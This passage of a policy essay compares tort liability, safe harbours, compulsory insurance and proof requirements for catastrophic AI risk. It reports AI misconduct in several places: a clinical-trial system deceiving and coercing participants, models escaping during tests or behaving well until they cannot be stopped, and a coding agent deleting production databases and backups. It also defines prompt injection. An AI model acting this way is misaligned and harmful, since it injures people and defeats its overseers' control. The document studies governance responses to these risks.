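When a company's AI causes a smaller harm, Weil would make the company also pay for the catastrophic risk it took. In his example, a company deploys an AI system to run a clinical trial, and the system deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each another $20 million in punitive damages, which are meant to deter rather than compensate.

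Suppose near misses are $k$ times as common as catastrophes, and a catastrophe would cost $H$. To make a company pay for the whole risk, each near miss has to cost it

$$D = \frac{H}{k}.$$

If every deployment like the one in Weil's example ended in either a near miss or a catastrophe, near misses would be about 500 times as common as catastrophes ($k$ ≈ 500), which gives his figure of $2 billion per near miss. The $10 billion firm would have a near miss about every two years and pay an average of $1 billion a year, equal to the average harm it imposes. But if $k$ were only 50, each near miss would have to cost the firm $20 billion, which it couldn't pay. The scheme works fully for this firm only if $k$ is at least 100.

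American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that awards should seldom reach ten times the compensation. Weil proposes an award of 200 times the compensation. An award of nine times would be $90 million, less than 5% of what he wants. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes dropping the malice requirement and putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

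Companies might also prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes, for instance by training a system to behave well in small matters. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would set the damages according to how closely the small harm is linked to the large risk. If the developer in the clinical trial had proved that its system couldn't act outside the trial's own software, the court should estimate a much smaller chance of catastrophe and award much less.

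In *The limits of liability*, Weil lists further gaps. Some catastrophes may come without a near miss. Victims of election interference would rarely have a claim, and a court might struggle to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the country. Governments, which can often block lawsuits against themselves, respond more to politics than to damages.

### Certificates and safe harbours

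A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a stated standard. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball suggests that the protection could end, or become easier to challenge in court, when damage exceeds a threshold such as $500 million.

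Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks juries without expertise would set erratic standards for AI. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a phone company can hardly listen to every call. He also points out that only about half the money from American injury lawsuits reaches the victims. That is a good reason to find a better way to compensate them, but it doesn't weaken deterrence, because the company pays the same amount wherever the money goes.

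A licensed body could require a proof before issuing a certificate, but proofs fit this scheme rather badly. The certificate protects developers against claims over misuse, such as a customer using a chatbot's advice to make a weapon, and no one can prove much about misuse. Engineers can more easily prove that a system stays inside its test environment, but Ball would leave developers open to lawsuits if a model escaped during testing and harmed people, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face.

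In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems be strictly liable by default. Where several companies shared responsibility, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could be crimes.

Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or trained with little computation, or that it was guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable. An official agency or an auditor it approved would have to accept the developer's safety case. Aguirre accepts either a proof of safety or a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm. The analysis would usually take less work, so few developers would choose the proof unless auditors were strict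 about what counts as negligible.

A legislature could also make a proof an affirmative defence, as the first version of SB 813 did with certificates. A developer would then have to produce the proof only if somebody sued. The rule would cost little for companies that never cause harm. But the court would have to judge the specification and the world model after an accident, with each side paying its own experts.

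### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their systems could be. An insurer would examine each system before its release, and a developer that couldn't find affordable cover or enough capital of its own couldn't deploy. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, he argues that this would restrain the developers who take catastrophic risks least seriously.

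Insurance fixes only a small part of the incentive problem. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. If the $10 billion firm bought that much, its expected payments, including a fair premium, would rise from $10 million to $30 million a year, or 3% of the expected harm. A single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of the roughly $1.1 trillion in spare capital held by American property and casualty insurers. Insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer makes up for that through inspections, policy conditions and prices.

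Trout warns that a badly designed insurance mandate would achieve little. If many companies had to buy general policies of about $100 million, insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He would require only frontier developers to buy cover, for specific catastrophes and at least $2 billion each, from a financially strong outside insurer. The insurers he consulted suggested that a few insurers might cover up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the amount covered. The premium for a typical cyberattack policy is 0.05 to 0.5%. He expects nobody would offer cover above $500 million without intervention.

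The government could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or force insurance companies to share the risk. The American nuclear industry already has pooled insurance. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. An AI insurer could use proofs as American Nuclear Insurers uses inspections, as engineering evidence in place of missing data on past losses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if more developers needed insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

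Trout and Weil disagree about capping liability. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recommended strict liability up to a limit, following the American law that has limited nuclear operators' liability since 1957. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the most extreme risks too.

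Liability cannot provide compensation after a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the courts, because no one could sue and no insurer would pay. The damages Weil proposes could deter such a catastrophe, but only if near misses came first. Trout hopes that insurers' efforts to prevent smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. That seems plausible for a system that escapes human control in stages, but much less so for one that behaves well until it can't be stopped.

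### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, insurers were dropping coverage of AI risks faster than legislators were requiring them to provide it. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard clauses, available since January, that let insurers exclude injuries and property damage linked to generative AI from companies' general liability policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. Berkley's would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) adds that exclusions are spreading and that most clients haven't checked their policies.

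Insurers fear correlated losses more than large single ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. A flaw in a widely used model could cause that many claims. A proof about a gatekeeper could reduce this risk if it covered the flaw shared by all copies of the model, but an error in a shared world model would create a new way for thousands of systems to fail together.

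Some insurers are selling cover instead. Leading cyber insurers now add clauses that explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, often with low limits. For example, a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay for losses when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the market is divided and has no clear standard.

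Insurers sometimes require particular safeguards. Cyber insurers have made customers use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password, and Trout imagines AI insurers requiring defences against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system. No insurer appears to have announced a lower premium for a formally verified AI system. For *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally, whose company is trying to give underwriters the evidence they need to price AI insurance at all.

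A discount might still be worth having. Suppose a developer pays 8% for $300 million of cover, or $24 million a year. If the insurer thinks that 30% of expected losses would come from unauthorised network access, and that a verified gatekeeper would prevent 90% of those, the fair discount is 27%, or about $6.5 million a year. That would pay for a $5 million proof within a year and a $50 million proof in nearly eight years. The developer would get no discount if the policy already excluded losses from unauthorised network access.

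In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, wiped the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds, using an access token with overly broad permissions. A gate could have prevented the backup deletion, and engineers could prove that it blocks any such command unless a person approves it. Infosecurity Magazine points out that many cyber policies assume an intruder, so they might not pay when a company's own agent does the damage. The company would suffer the loss itself, so it would have a reason to buy the gate even without liability or insurance.

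### Harm that nobody can trace

Omohundro thinks liability will become unworkable as AI advances, because a victim has to know whom to sue. People have downloaded Meta's open models more than a billion times, and anyone can retrain one on an inexpensive graphics card and use it anonymously. A capable AI system could also break into a computer, then erase the records of the attack or make it look like someone else's work.

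If a court can trace only a fraction $q$ of harms to the company that caused them, the company expects to pay only $q$ times the harm. A court can correct this by dividing the damages by $q$, so if it traces one case in ten, it awards ten times the harm. But no multiplier helps when $q$ is zero, and the larger award may exceed what the company can pay.

Omohundro's fix relies on the signed histories he wants cloud providers to keep, which would show who made and changed each model. Sony already makes cameras that cryptographically sign their pictures so that others can detect changes. Social media sites could refuse AI-generated content that lacks a signed history, and drone makers could block unidentified models from controlling their drones. He prefers provable contracts, which would block a forbidden action instead of identifying the culprit afterwards.

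Anonymous users could ignore a legal proof requirement as easily as they could ignore liability, which is another reason to prefer gates on DNA synthesisers and drones to proofs about models. When a company is identifiable, evidence is often hard to get. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to establish liability, and propose better documentation. A deposited proof would be useful documentation because lawyers could see exactly which assumptions the developer had made.

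### Liability compared with a mandate

A proof requirement fixes the kind of evidence a developer must supply, while liability lets developers choose their methods. Weil thinks regulators are good at making companies adopt established practices but poor at making them search for better ones. If researchers learned to read a model's intentions reliably, a strictly liable developer could use that method at once, but a developer under a proof requirement would still need a proof. Legislators could reduce the problem by accepting any sound guarantee, but the law would still exclude good evidence that fell short of one.

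Liability also doesn't require the law to define deployment, because a developer is liable for an attack during an internal test just as it is for one after release. But lawsuits can take years, and the developer may have released several newer systems before a court rules. Weil replies that companies respond to the expectation of paying, so lawmakers should announce the damages in advance. Compulsory insurance, like a proof requirement, takes effect before any harm occurs.

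Under a proof requirement, officials need a specification and a world model before anyone is hurt, whereas a court awarding ordinary compensation needs to know only who caused the harm and how much it cost. To award Weil's punitive damages, the court must also estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If a jury in the clinical trial case put that chance at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall to $200 million. At 2%, it would rise to $20 billion and bankrupt the $10 billion firm. A jury would know more after a failure than a regulator does beforehand, as Weil argues, but a tenfold error still seems quite possible.

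Liability also creates problems for open-weight models. Ball argues that any liability rule would in practice be strict liability for these models, because a developer can always put better safeguards on a model that it keeps on its own computers. If insurance were compulsory, a publisher would have to pay for it even if its free model earned nothing. Yet liability is less restrictive than requiring the publisher to prove every later copy safe, because the publisher of a harmless model could release it and never pay damages. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its model to build a weapon, but not if a published model only helped rivals catch up and the added competition made another company careless. He suggests that some direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

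### Using both

Governments can combine liability with a proof requirement. A law could require proofs of only a few exact properties and make developers strictly liable for harm the proofs don't cover, which would be tougher than a duty of reasonable care. The threat of damages would give developers a reason to look for failures that no specification describes.

Aguirre combines liability with direct rules. Systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would need official approval before training and, before deployment, a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is below a set level. Systems trained with more than $10^{27}$ calculations would stay illegal until an international agreement raised the limit. The Common Dreams article proposes a federal licence that would require independent evaluation, insurance and compensation funds. Executives who overrode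 safety findings would face penalties that neither their company nor its insurer could pay for them. These penalties would deter a company close to bankruptcy more than damages alone, because its executives would still have something to lose.

If a safe harbour freed a developer with a proof from all claims, the developer would have little reason to buy insurance, and no insurer would inspect its world model. A better safe harbour would remove strict liability only for the properties the proof covers, and the developer would keep paying for insurance against errors in the proof's assumptions.

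Insurers could also test whether proofs reduce losses before legislators require them. Trout cites the airbag, which insurers promoted and then lobbied the government to make compulsory. If AI insurers gave discounts for verified gatekeepers, their claims records would show within a few years how many losses the gatekeepers prevented. A legislature could then require the ones that worked, at least for common failures such as deleted databases. A few years of claims would reveal almost nothing about whether gatekeepers prevent rare catastrophes.
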